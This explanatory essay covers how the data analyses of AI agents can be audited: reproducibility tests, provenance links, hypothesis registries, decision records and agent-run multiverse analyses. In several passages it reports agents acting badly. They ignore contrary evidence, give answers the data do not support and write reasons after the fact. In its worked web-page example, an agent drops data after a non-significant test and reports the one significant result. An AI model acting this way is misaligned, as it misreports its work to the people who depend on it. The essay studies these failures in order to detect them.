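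But the saved program can't detect a change in what a column means. If next year's file gives costs in thousands of dollars under the old column name, the check passes and $15.4 million is read as $15,400. Someone would probably notice that, but a redefined status code could easily go unnoticed. Pawlak and colleagues suggest comparing each new file's description with the old one, which would catch a change in the range of costs but not every change in meaning. They haven't tested this yet.

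Another of their tools explains charts for city officials. A program compares every number in the model's text with the statistics it calculated from the data. When the researchers replaced a correct figure of 14.82% with 13.9%, the program removed the sentence. But it only checks that a number appears somewhere among the statistics. For example, one explanation stated that a city's share of residual waste fell from 23.43% to 15.01%. If the model had written that the share rose from 15.01% to 23.43%, both numbers would still have passed.

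The evidence for the design is still limited. A small model running on a laptop passed all three benchmark tasks in three attempts each, but the tasks all used the same dataset, and the accuracy of the larger applications has not been measured.

### Rebuilding a result from the written method

Many readers can't check code, so the description of the method matters too. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, tested whether such descriptions are complete enough to rebuild the result. Their framework, known as AIRepr, uses two language models. The analyst model writes a workflow (the steps of the analysis in words), the code and a conclusion. The inspector model receives the workflow and a few essentials such as file names, but not the original code, and writes its own code. The workflow counts as reproducible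 if

$$o(C_A) = o(C_I)$$

where $C_A$ is the analyst's code, $C_I$ is the inspector's code and $o$ is the result of running it. The score is the share of tasks where the two results agree.

In the web-page example, if the workflow listed both the 14-day window and the removal of staff accounts, the inspector would get the same p-value, 0.025. If it listed only the window, the inspector would probably keep the staff accounts and get 0.093, and the mismatch would show that a step was missing.

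Zeng and colleagues ran this test on 1,032 tasks with five models, all now old. On the hardest set, the inspector could reproduce 55 to 72% of the analyses by OpenAI's o3-mini, depending on the prompt, but only 13 to 28% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two human experts, the figure was 66.5%.

With GPT-4o, the share rose from 43% to 49% when the prompt told the model that a person should be able to repeat the analysis from the workflow alone. It reached 59% when the model got a second attempt after a failed inspection. Working in a loop sometimes lowered the share. When Llama 3.3 could run code, look at the output and revise its approach, its share fell from 24% to 13%, probably because its final workflow referred back to earlier steps without repeating them. Today's coding agents also work in loops, so their final summaries may have the same weakness.

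Reproducible analyses were also more often correct, but easy tasks would tend to produce analyses that are both. Zeng and colleagues argue that better reproducibility improves accuracy. They found that accuracy rose by about four percentage points among the analyses that the models redid after feedback from the inspector, though part of this gain may come from having a second attempt.

The same experiment also shows that a reproducible result can be wrong. At its best, o3-mini had a reproducible workflow for 72% of the hardest tasks, but no model answered more than 36% of those tasks correctly. So at least half of o3-mini's reproducible results were wrong, judged by the benchmark's answers. Some of these tasks may have more than one defensible answer, which would make the true share lower. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake.

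### What published methods leave open

Kohler and colleagues later gave stronger agents the same kind of test, using 48 economics and political science papers whose results other people had already reproduced with the original code. The agents received the data, a description of the methods extracted from each paper, and the results tables with the numbers removed. They had to write the code from scratch and fill in the tables.

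Depending on the agent, 78 to 91% of regression coefficients had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 running in software called OpenCode, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals, but even this agent reproduced only a little over a fifth of tables almost exactly.

The most common cause of a mismatch was the paper itself, which left out or misdescribed something in the original code. An AI model made these diagnoses, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the examples are convincing:

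| What the paper left out | What Claude Code assumed | What the original code used |
|---|---|---|
| Which party code means Democrat | 100 | 200 |
| Which answers count as support for Democrats | A1 and A2 | A4 and A5 |
| Which version of a test statistic to report | The software package's default | A different version, called Kleibergen-Paap |

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 chose correctly in all three cases. When an agent guesses correctly, the result hides the gap in the paper. AIRepr has the same problem, because an inspector that tends to make the same choices as the analyst will fill in missing steps the same way and report success. This is most likely when both are the same model, as when GPT-4o inspected its own workflows.

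When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers, the overall grade of most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. They conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what the researchers did, while the paper explains why.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much agents use the written method. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a specific claim and a dataset from each of 180 studies. Among the 169 studies with a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion in 80%, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. Removing the methods section left that second figure at 24%, and providing only the abstract lowered it to 22%.

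This fits the finding that methods sections often omit the details that matter. It could also mean that the model followed its own habits whatever the text contained. (For some studies, the original data weren't available and the model analysed data from a later replication, so a perfect score was never possible.) Either way, a useful control for tests like AIRepr would be to give a second inspector the question and the data but no workflow. If that inspector gets the same result, the first inspector's match doesn't show that the workflow was complete.

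Human researchers also have a low rate of exact matches. In 82 studies that both the model and humans reanalysed, the model recovered the effect size in 40% and the humans in 28%. Holtdirk and colleagues caution against reading this as a contest, since the humans were free to choose their own defensible methods.

### Linking claims about text to passages

An agent's analysis of interviews may have no formula to re-run. A researcher who uploads 23 transcripts to a chatbot and asks for the main themes gets a summary, usually without a record of which passages the model used. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) presents a spreadsheet tool that sends each document or passage to the model separately. The tool stores the text, prompt and answer side by side, so a reader can trace a total back to the rows that produced it.

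Lu and colleagues tried the tool on 23 published interviews about data curation. GPT 5.2 looked for three topics, including ethics review boards and consent procedures, and quoted the supporting passages. Two passes over the transcripts agreed perfectly on which interviews mentioned each topic, and the results were close to the original researcher's. But the model counted more mentions than the original study did, with 43 or 44 of ethics review instead of 33, and 40 or 41 of consent instead of 28.

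Comparing the two passes would not have revealed this, because the model overcounted (or the original researcher undercounted) in the same way both times. With the quoted passages stored next to each count, someone could read the extra mentions and decide which total is right. Lu and colleagues haven't settled the question, and point out that a tool can produce a complete audit trail that no one reads.

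Separate records also work less well for questions that depend on several passages. The tool can't judge passages together unless it treats them as a single long text, which makes the answer harder to trace. In the Hugging Face investigation, a message often made sense only to someone who knew what its author had just read elsewhere. An agent that judged each message alone could have misunderstood most of them, even if it recorded every judgement perfectly.

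### When the links work but the conclusion doesn't follow

Each of these designs guarantees something different:

| Design | What a working link shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Science's history | Which commands produced this output | The choice of method |
| Saved program | The same program produced each year's figure | The meaning of a column |
| Number matching | The number is among the calculated statistics | What the sentence says about it |
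| AIRepr | A second model got the same result from the written steps | A mistake both models made |
| QualAnalyzer | Which text and prompt led to each judgement | The judgement itself |
| Kosmos | Which notebook or paper a statement cites | Whether that source supports the statement |

Kosmos provides the best evidence on the last of these. It executes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers in a single run of up to 12 hours. To test its accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them without opening the cited code or papers. The scientists checked statements about data by doing their own analysis, and statements about the literature by searching for support.

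| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

These percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations, of which 11 were accurate. With so few, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the gap in accuracy between statements about data and interpretations is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap may even understate the problem, because the scientists judged each interpretation on the assumption that the findings behind it were correct. If an interpretation depends on one statement about data, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are correct is about 0.855 × 0.579, or 50%.

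One of the wrong statements about data was that two substances in mouse brains had a very strong negative correlation. A scientist who repeated the analysis found that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The real correlation was weak and not significant. A reader who followed the citation would have found a notebook containing a calculation, but would have had to compare its values with the raw data to see the problem.

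Errors of interpretation are harder to find by following links, because the numbers can all be right. In cooled mice, unsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of brain fats, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the brain was adapting its membranes to the cold. The scientist who reviewed this conclusion pointed out that the untreated mice, at 30.6%, didn't differ significantly from either group, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes.

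Another interpretation from the same experiment passed. The researchers had activated the same brain cells in both the cooled and the warm mice, so Kosmos attributed a change found only in the cooled mice to temperature rather than the activation. This inference was sound because the experiment's design had ruled out the obvious alternative. A citation to the notebook would look the same whether the interpretation was sound or not.

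Some automatic checks test more than where a number came from. When Pawlak and colleagues extract holdings from bank statements, a program multiplies quantity by price and compares the result with the stated value, so 1,250 units at 102.35 should be worth 127,937.50. A person then compares the sum of the holdings with the total printed on the statement. These checks work because the statement contains the same information twice, so they can't be used on an interpretation of mouse brains, which has no printed total to compare it with.

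Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a Kosmos claim is accurate, new and important. Each of the three or four discoveries in a typical report rests on about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, roughly five of them would be wrong, even though all would have citations. Newer systems may do better, but a reader would still need to know the subject well to find the errors.

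In the web-page example, the owner could follow the links from the 9.7% figure to the line of code that removed ten staff accounts, but the links wouldn't show why the agent removed them.

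## How can an agent record its hypotheses and decisions while it works?

The owner could learn why the agent removed the staff accounts only if the agent wrote down its reason. An ordinary trace may include the reason, mixed in with error messages and file listings. Several researchers and developers want agents to keep a clearer record as they work, but they differ on how much it should contain. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol has an agent register each hypothesis with a probability, then revise the probability as evidence comes in. Trattner argues for a short record of the choices that AI shaped. AI Researcher Hub, a publishing platform, captures the whole run.

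The evidence so far shows that capable agents can keep detailed records, but not that the records contain the agents' real reasons or that keeping them leads to better conclusions.

### A hypothesis with a probability attached

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for agents that try to explain why something happens. Takahara and Mizoguchi argue that neither the agent nor a person can easily trace in an ordinary log which hypotheses the agent considered and how the evidence changed its view. They cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of traces and revised a refuted belief in only about a quarter of cases.

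The protocol adds a registry to the agent's usual tools. For each hypothesis, the registry stores an identifier, a statement in plain language, a prediction that a test could check, any earlier hypotheses it grew out of, its current state, and a belief. The belief is the probability that the agent currently assigns to the hypothesis being true. The agent works with the registry through seven tools:

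| Tool | What it does | Rule that the software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Adds a hypothesis with a starting belief and a reason | None on the starting belief |
| Attach evidence | Records a result, whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis or is inconclusive, and the new belief with a reason | For a calculation or analysis, the belief changes only if the agent certifies the result as trustworthy |
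| Change state | Marks a hypothesis as under test, supported, refuted or dormant | "Supported" needs a belief of at least 0.8, and "refuted" needs 0.2 or less |
| Refine | Creates a revised version of a hypothesis | The original must already have evidence or a verdict |
| Merge | Combines hypotheses about the same question | The originals must already have evidence or a verdict |
| List | Shows the competing hypotheses with their beliefs | Reading only |
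| Get | Shows the full history of one hypothesis | Reading only |

The software never overwrites or deletes an entry. It also links each entry to the previous one with a hash, so altering an old entry would break the chain.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three problems in materials science. The agent had to find out which crystal structure a particular machine-learning model of atoms favours for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. It could calculate the favoured structure for any single compound, but it had to work out the general rule itself. It couldn't recall this rule, because the rule depends on how that one model behaves.

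In one of the families, two kinds of metal atom share a set of positions in the crystal. The metals can alternate in every direction, form layers or columns, or mix at random. The agent proposed that the arrangement depends on whether the electronic states of the two metals are compatible. This is a plausible textbook explanation, and the agent gave it a belief of 0.50. After testing, the belief fell to 0.14 and the agent marked the hypothesis as refuted. It then proposed a refined version, in which the arrangement depends on how well the two metals complement each other in exchanging and sharing electrons. Its belief in this version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, so the agent rejected it too.

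After the two failures, the agent looked for exceptions caused by other atoms in the crystal, and these became part of the final rule. Another hypothesis was that differences in size and bonding can produce the alternating pattern even when the metals have similar charges. The agent's belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and it also became part of the rule. The agent's final belief in the rule was 0.96. A report that contained only the rule would have left out the textbook explanation and the evidence against it.

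The stored probabilities also let a reader work out how strongly the agent took each result. In another run, one piece of evidence lowered a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. The odds fell from 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 to 0.16/0.84 = 0.19, so the last term must be about 0.35. This means the agent treated the result as roughly 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A materials scientist could judge whether that is reasonable. The protocol doesn't include this check, because the agent simply states its new belief. If the agent had stated 0.25, the hypothesis would have stayed open.

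### What the experiments compared

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that writes a plan, carries it out and revises it. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and had the same goal and computational tools, and each ran three times. The researchers then sorted the steps of every run into proposals, tests, evidence, belief updates, judgements and revisions.

The planning agent spent 83% of these steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time, and a judgement followed a belief update 40% of the time.

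Much of this difference comes from the design of the tools. An agent with the protocol attaches evidence and changes its belief in a single call, which the researchers counted as both evidence and a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool and no instruction to state its beliefs. So the comparison shows that GPT-5.5 uses the protocol when it has it, but not that the protocol improves its reasoning. Takahara and Mizoguchi don't report whether the planning agent's explanations were worse.

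They also ran one of the tasks with two weaker models, again three times each:

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Longest chain of refinements and merges | Hypotheses started from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 62% |

GPT-5.5 reached a conclusion on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Anyone who read only the registry would have thought it had run no tests. The current leading models are stronger than all three, so they can presumably follow the protocol, but users who choose a small model to save money may get an incomplete record.

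The larger weakness is that the agent judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a belief above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two readings of this: the agent may have given high starting beliefs only to good ideas, or it may not have tested its favourites hard enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported", so the threshold can't have been much of a hurdle for many of them. (Their parents did at least have evidence behind them.)

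In each task the agent also tested its final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined. This test is better evidence for the rule than the agent's stated belief in it, because a wrong rule could have failed the test. The researchers suggest having a program or a separate agent check the evidence in the rest of the record, which the registry would make fairly easy.

### A short record of the choices AI shaped

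Most data analysis doesn't need a tree of 15 hypotheses. Trattner proposes a much shorter record, which researchers keep as they work so that others can check the choices AI influenced. For example, AI systems now help researchers choose what to study, and a finished paper seldom explains that choice.

Readers can't check an agent's choices from the statement of AI use that journals ask for. "We used Claude Code to analyse the data" would be equally true of all four results in the web-page example. The owner couldn't learn from it that anyone had considered a 7-day window, or why the agent had preferred 14 days.

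Two surveys of papers support the distinction. Muellerklein's *TRACE* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models and found that they routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it suggested or which suggestions the researchers rejected. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* examined preprints from the biology server bioRxiv and found that papers that disclosed AI use did not reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure named the tool and described its purpose.

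Several formats for such records already exist. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes that researchers describe the task, the tool, the prompts, what they did with the output and how a person verified it. The *decision tracking* feature of thoth, a package for the statistics language R, follows the analysis more closely by storing what the analyst checked, observed and decided. In its example, the analyst removes a sample from the treated group after seeing on a plot that it looks like the untreated ones.

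Muellerklein also built software that runs alongside an AI tool and records who proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether the researcher accepted, revised or rejected it. Such a record would capture what most people in the farming trial left out of their own accounts. In five projects at the University of California, Berkeley, people and AI proposed decisions about equally often, and people corrected or overrode the AI's work a little over 12% of the time. The second figure doesn't measure how often the AI was wrong, because people can only correct the mistakes they notice.

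### A sample record for the web-page analysis

In the invented run, the agent could have kept a record like this:

| | Purchase window | Staff accounts | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 14 days after the visit | Remove all ten | 14 days, staff removed |
| Options | 7 or 14 days | Keep or remove | Any one of the four results, or all of them |
| Already seen | Column names and first few rows, but no results | The first test (p = 0.093); all ten saw the old page, and six bought something | All four results |
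| Reason | Some buyers take more than a week to return | Staff are not ordinary customers | Keeps the window chosen at the start |
| Effect on the result | With staff removed, p is 0.025 at 14 days and 0.053 at 7 days | At 14 days, p falls from 0.093 to 0.025 | The only result of the four below 0.05 |

The row for what the agent had already seen is probably the most useful. The agent chose the 14-day window before it had any results, so it can't have chosen it to make the difference significant. But it removed the staff accounts after a test had missed the threshold. The removal may still be right, but its timing gives the owner a reason to examine it first. The agent had seen all four results when it picked one to report, so its reason for that choice deserves the most suspicion.

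The agent can't fill in the last row until it has run the alternative and seen its effect. It should then add the effect as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. If it never tries 7 days, it should write "not tested", which would still give the owner information that the report leaves out.

### Publishing the whole trajectory

A short record includes only the choices that somebody recognised as choices when they made them. AI Researcher Hub avoids this limitation by recording everything. According to its introductory essay, written by an AI agent and edited by the platform's creator, Shiro Takagi, the most valuable parts of a research record are the events whose importance nobody knows at the time. To capture them, a person would have to write down everything, which takes about as much effort as the research itself. But an agent works entirely on a computer, so software can log each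 command and file change as it happens, with almost no extra effort.

After one setup step, the platform records tool calls, file changes and finished outputs on a timeline. It also stores decisions as separate events in the form "chose A over B, because…". The agent can publish a summary at milestones, and the platform keeps the earlier versions when the summary is revised. Other agents can comment on a single event, such as an experiment or a decision, whereas a conventional review judges the paper as a whole. The person's role is to give the first instruction and press the button that makes the project public.

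The argument about cost is convincing for recording actions but weaker for recording the reasons behind them. A program can log that an agent deleted ten rows, but the agent still has to write down why. Reading transcripts also costs money, roughly $300 each in the Hugging Face investigation.

The platform's public pages summarize what the agent did and leave out the raw inputs and outputs, to avoid leaking passwords and similar secrets. As a result, an outsider might not be able to recalculate a number. The platform also deletes private projects after a day without activity, so someone reading the trajectory of a published run wouldn't see any other runs that the user had discarded.

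The essay is frank that nobody yet knows whether agents' comments improve the research or whether a community of agents can sustain itself.

Individual analysts have simpler habits. In *How to Do Agentic Data Science*, Ma (2026) has his agent keep a journal in one file that it may add to but never overwrite. He also writes in it, noting odd patterns and gut feelings as he looks at the data. Each experiment gets its own dated folder for scripts, data and plots, and the agent must list anything that looked strange during a run.

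Unlike a journal that only the agent keeps, a shared journal can show what the person thought before the agent made a suggestion. If an analyst in the farming trial had written "count each farm equally" and then switched after the agent argued for weighting by production, the journal would have recorded the change.

F(AI²)R's *Logbook* (2026) is an example of such a journal. Each entry has a date, an author, the files that changed, a paragraph on the decision or outcome, and a list of next steps. Claude Opus 4.7, directed by the project's owner, wrote the first entry when it set up the project. A separate file holds a detailed machine-readable record, so the logbook can stay short.

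### Are the written reasons the real ones?

An agent may make a choice first and invent a reason afterwards. Lachance (2026), a software developer who has agents write a decision record for each new feature, describes something close to this in *IDRs as records of intent*. When the prompt was vague, the agent often just described what it was going to build anyway. One record, for a change of database format, had a long, nearly unreadable context section but didn't explain what the new format was for.

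This is one developer's experience with software, but a data analysis could easily have the same problem. For example, the note "We used a 14-day window to capture purchases made within 14 days" is phrased as a reason but only restates the choice.

An agent can also write down a sound observation and then ignore it. In a chemistry example from Ríos-García and colleagues, an agent had to identify a molecule from its spectrum. The structure it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the data showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and still kept the structure as its final answer.

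*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this more systematically by altering the evidence in scientific tasks. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents reported that the data didn't support an answer, then gave the original answer anyway. The Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. When the evidence was reversed, only 61% of runs followed it. If an agent reports that the data don't support an answer and then gives one, its decision record could be accurate in every line and still not explain the conclusion. But the record would at least put the doubt next to the answer, where a reader could see the mismatch.

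These experiments, and the earlier ones in which models relied on hints without mentioning them, test the objection only indirectly, and nobody seems to have tested it on the records that these proposals would produce. One could test the agent's recorded reason for removing the staff accounts by changing the results it sees, as suggested for the two purchase windows. If the agent removes the accounts because staff are not ordinary customers, it should remove them about equally often whether the first test gives 0.02 or 0.093. If it removes them mostly when the first result is disappointing, the recorded reason is at best incomplete.

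If an agent records its reason for an analysis before seeing the result, it can't have invented the reason to justify that result. A record that nobody can overwrite preserves the order of the entries. This offers some protection, but an agent could still run a quick calculation, see the answer and only then register a hypothesis that fits it, and a reader would need the full log to notice.

Software can also check whether the agent followed the recorded decisions. DADR (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format in which people accept or reject each decision, and a program then assesses whether the code conforms. Such a check might have helped in the eye study, where the code kept using the number of injections although the plan had excluded it. A language model can also draft DADR records from existing code. The draft may describe the choices well, but code rarely contains the reasons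 for them, so the model would often have to guess.

### Will anyone read the record?

*Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), from the software company Cognitect, argued for a short, separate note on each major decision because nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. Without a record of the reasons for an old decision, a newcomer to a project may have to accept it blindly. Agents have made the problem of unread documents worse, since they can write pages of explanation in seconds. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) says reasoning traces are usually too long for people to review.

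Lachance now cringes at the long database record and prefers one about automating software releases. It states the problem, two goals and one thing the change won't do, then describes the solution in a few lines. Anyone who needs more detail can look at the code. *AI and the PI* similarly recommends that laboratories write reports covering the important assumptions, the approaches researchers rejected and the remaining uncertainty, which full transcripts rarely make clear.

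A short record leaves out any choice the agent didn't recognise as one. In the eye study, the agent would probably not have recorded using `<` instead of `<=`. This is a good reason to keep a full automatic log as well, and to link each short entry to the relevant part.

In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) try to address the lack of reading time directly with TRACE-OS, software that records what a researcher asked of an agent, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result. (The project is unrelated to Muellerklein's, despite the name.) Work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so it can't slip into a paper just because everyone was too busy to look at it. A hurried researcher could still click "accept" without reading, and the record would then give a false impression of care.

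No one has tested whether people read short records more carefully or find more mistakes with them. The nearest evidence comes from the DiscoveryAgent experiment, in which AI auditors found fewer altered claims when the logs were less well organised.

### Does keeping a record change the analysis?

This objection has the most direct evidence, though still not much. The comparison between the planning agent and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol shows that an agent with a registry uses its steps differently. Takahara and Mizoguchi intended this, since they want the protocol to discipline the research as well as document it.

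The change could be an improvement, as it was when Chen and Arifuzzaman's planning routine led Claude Haiku to mention more hazards. But an agent may also stick with an idea because it has registered it, or inflate its confidence to 0.8 because the protocol calls for every hypothesis to reach a conclusion. "Supported" was the most common outcome in all three materials tasks. The agent may have kept refining its ideas until they were right, but the experiments can't rule out that it held on to registered ideas or inflated its confidence.

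A better test would use data with a known answer. Researchers could have an agent keep a record in some runs, chosen at random, and not in others, then compare the errors, the estimates and the number of alternatives tried. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite plan a pilot study that compares research teams with and without their system. They say their good experiences with it so far can't establish that it improves the quality of research.

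Requiring people to record their decisions may also make them less willing to admit some of them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague disclosure rules are driving researchers to hide their use of AI. The same could happen with decision records, especially if an honest entry such as "removed staff after the first test was not significant" attracts more criticism than leaving it out. To limit the burden, *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* suggests reserving detailed documentation for cases where AI did work such as data analysis, and requiring little more than a brief declaration for help with spelling or grammar.

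## How can readers see the analyses that would have ended differently?

A decision record might show that the agent considered a 7-day window and rejected it, but the owner won't know how that window would have affected the result unless somebody runs the analysis with it. Agents have made it practical to run thousands of these alternative analyses. In the largest attempt so far, agents retested the main claims of 324 finance papers, and on average a quarter of the defensible analyses supported the published claim.

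Figures like this depend heavily on who lists the alternative analyses, and they can't reveal a fault that all of those analyses share. Telling an agent to try to disprove the conclusion, or hiding the names in the data, can sometimes expose such a fault.

### Building a multiverse with agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, chose papers that rely on natural experiments, meaning events such as a new law that affect some firms and not others. For each paper, agents gathered or rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then built the multiverse in four steps:

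1. One agent listed every choice that could affect the estimate, and the options a careful analyst might take. The median paper had 26 choices and 215 options.
2. A second agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and picked the four to eight choices it thought mattered most. It also fixed the method for calculating p-values.
3. A third agent ran every combination of the remaining options for those choices, typically 192 analyses per paper, and another checked its code.
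4. The researchers counted the analyses that supported the claim, meaning that the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10.

The second step was necessary because 26 choices with eight options each would give about 3 × 10²³ combinations, too many to run. The second agent had to guess which choices mattered, but it did so before any agent had estimated an alternative, so it couldn't drop an option for giving an unwelcome result.

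On average, 25% of a paper's analyses supported its claim, and 23% of the papers had no supporting analyses. The estimates had the same sign as the published result 68% of the time, so claims lost statistical significance more often than they reversed.

The low support doesn't mean that three-quarters of the findings are wrong, because some of it reflects imperfect copies of the data. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, and for most of the others they worked from newer versions of the original databases. They reproduced 83% of the main estimates when they had the authors' materials and 39% when they didn't. A true effect can also lose significance when an analysis option adds noise.

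The comparison is fairer when limited to the claims that the agents did reproduce. Among those, the authors' original analysis supported the claim in 81% of cases, using the second agent's method for p-values. Support fell to 64% when one choice changed and to 47% when three or more did. Robustness tables in published papers usually change one choice at a time, so they tend to make a result look more robust than it is.

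An agent also picked out the four to six choices that most threatened each claim, and found that the authors had written nothing about 42% of them. A second model checked a sample of these choices and put the figure at 34%, so the 42% is approximate.

### Which choice moves the result?

In 50 of the 306 papers that reported an effect in a particular direction, there was a single choice for which the claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in at most 10% under another. In one paper about a state law, 61% of all the analyses supported the claim, but the share was 100% with one estimator, 81% with a second and 2% with a third. A reader who sees this breakdown can ask which estimator suits the problem, a question the overall figure wouldn't have prompted.

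Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, measure a choice's influence by comparing analyses that differ in that choice alone:

$$I_i = \Lambda_{b}\left(\Phi\left(\{f(j,b)\}_{j}\right)\right)$$

Here $i$ is the choice, $j$ is one of its options, $b$ is one combination of options for all the other choices, and $f(j,b)$ is the result of the analysis that uses $j$ and $b$. $\Phi$ measures how far the results spread as the option changes, and $\Lambda$ summarises those spreads across all the combinations $b$. For example, $\Phi$ can be the range and $\Lambda$ the average.

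In the web-page example, changing the window moves the difference between the pages by about 1.0 percentage point, with or without the staff accounts. Removing the staff accounts moves it by about 1.3 points in either window. The choice of whether to include staff accounts therefore matters slightly more, and it is also the one that may involve a fault.

As a shortcut, researchers often fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices. Rewolinski and colleagues built a small artificial multiverse to show how this can fail. Switching either of two choices moved a model's accuracy by five points, up or down depending on the other choice. A third choice always moved it by four points in the same direction. The changes from the first two cancelled out, so the regression gave them an importance of zero, even though they were the most influential. In a real multiverse about whether people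 take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously, a regression explained only about half of the variation.

### Do readers make use of the alternatives?

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants stated what they believed about a question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, before and after looking at AI-generated analyses. Each person saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine analyses side by side for another. The single analysis was always one of the two most extreme of the nine.

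People relied less on an extreme result when they could also see results from other analyses. The weight they gave it fell by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses had only a little more effect than showing three, so a short selection may be enough. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because most reports don't contain the most extreme result available.

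Readers also rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific covariate or model. But a display of alternatives doesn't guarantee good judgement either, and one participant simply chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs. (Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tried a similar idea for questions without numerical answers, such as whether to fear death, and their 15 participants said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer.)

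### Recovering the choices from finished analyses

A choice can enter a grid like Gao and Xiao's only if an agent or a person thinks of it first. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to find the choices in analyses that already exist. They used it on 223 analyses of the soccer-referee data, of which 204 came from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. Language models do most of the work with fixed prompts, in five stages that give the tool its name:

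1. **Segment.** A model separates the lines of each script that carry out a decision from those that don't, and links each decision to any matching sentence in the report. This produced 3,946 decisions.
2. **Canonicalize.** The model merges different descriptions of the same action. Two descriptions count as the same if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did, and doubtful cases stay separate. This left 777 options.
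3. **Organize.** The model groups rival options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in one script. An analyst can adjust for a player's position and also for the league, so those belong to different forks. Nobody can both keep and drop the players without a skin-tone rating, so those options belong to the same fork. This gave 317 forks.
4. **Plot.** A viewer displays the forks and options with the code behind each one.
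5. **Evaluate.** Audits throughout the process look for doubtful groupings, and a person decides what to do about them.

Most of the 317 forks appeared in only a few analyses. To find the ones where analysts really disagreed, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of analyses that took option $k$, and the analyses that never reached the fork count as one more option. An even split between two options gives $N = 2$, and a split of 90% to 10% gives $N = 1.2$. Seventeen forks counted as pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and its $N$ was above 1.5.

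They then compared their map with the fixed list that Bertran and colleagues had used to classify the same analyses. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the main decisions on that list. But 60% of the decisions that ForkSCOPE found most often were missing from the list, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. A common decision doesn't necessarily affect the conclusion, but Balaji and colleagues point to a case in the original experiment where a decision outside the list did. A multiverse built from the list would have held that decision fixed, so its range of results would have been too narrow.

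The recovered map is less useful for showing which choices changed the answer. When agents choose freely, two analyses rarely differ in just one respect, so Balaji and colleagues had to fit a model to the results, as in the shortcut that Rewolinski and colleagues warn about. On analyses not used to fit it, the model explained 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the estimated odds ratios (on a log scale). The method for calculating standard errors was most strongly linked to the verdict, but this is only a correlation.

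The two approaches could work well together. Researchers could let agents analyse the data freely, use ForkSCOPE to recover the choices they made, and then run the important ones as a grid in which analyses do differ by one choice at a time. ForkSCOPE's output is already compatible with existing multiverse software.

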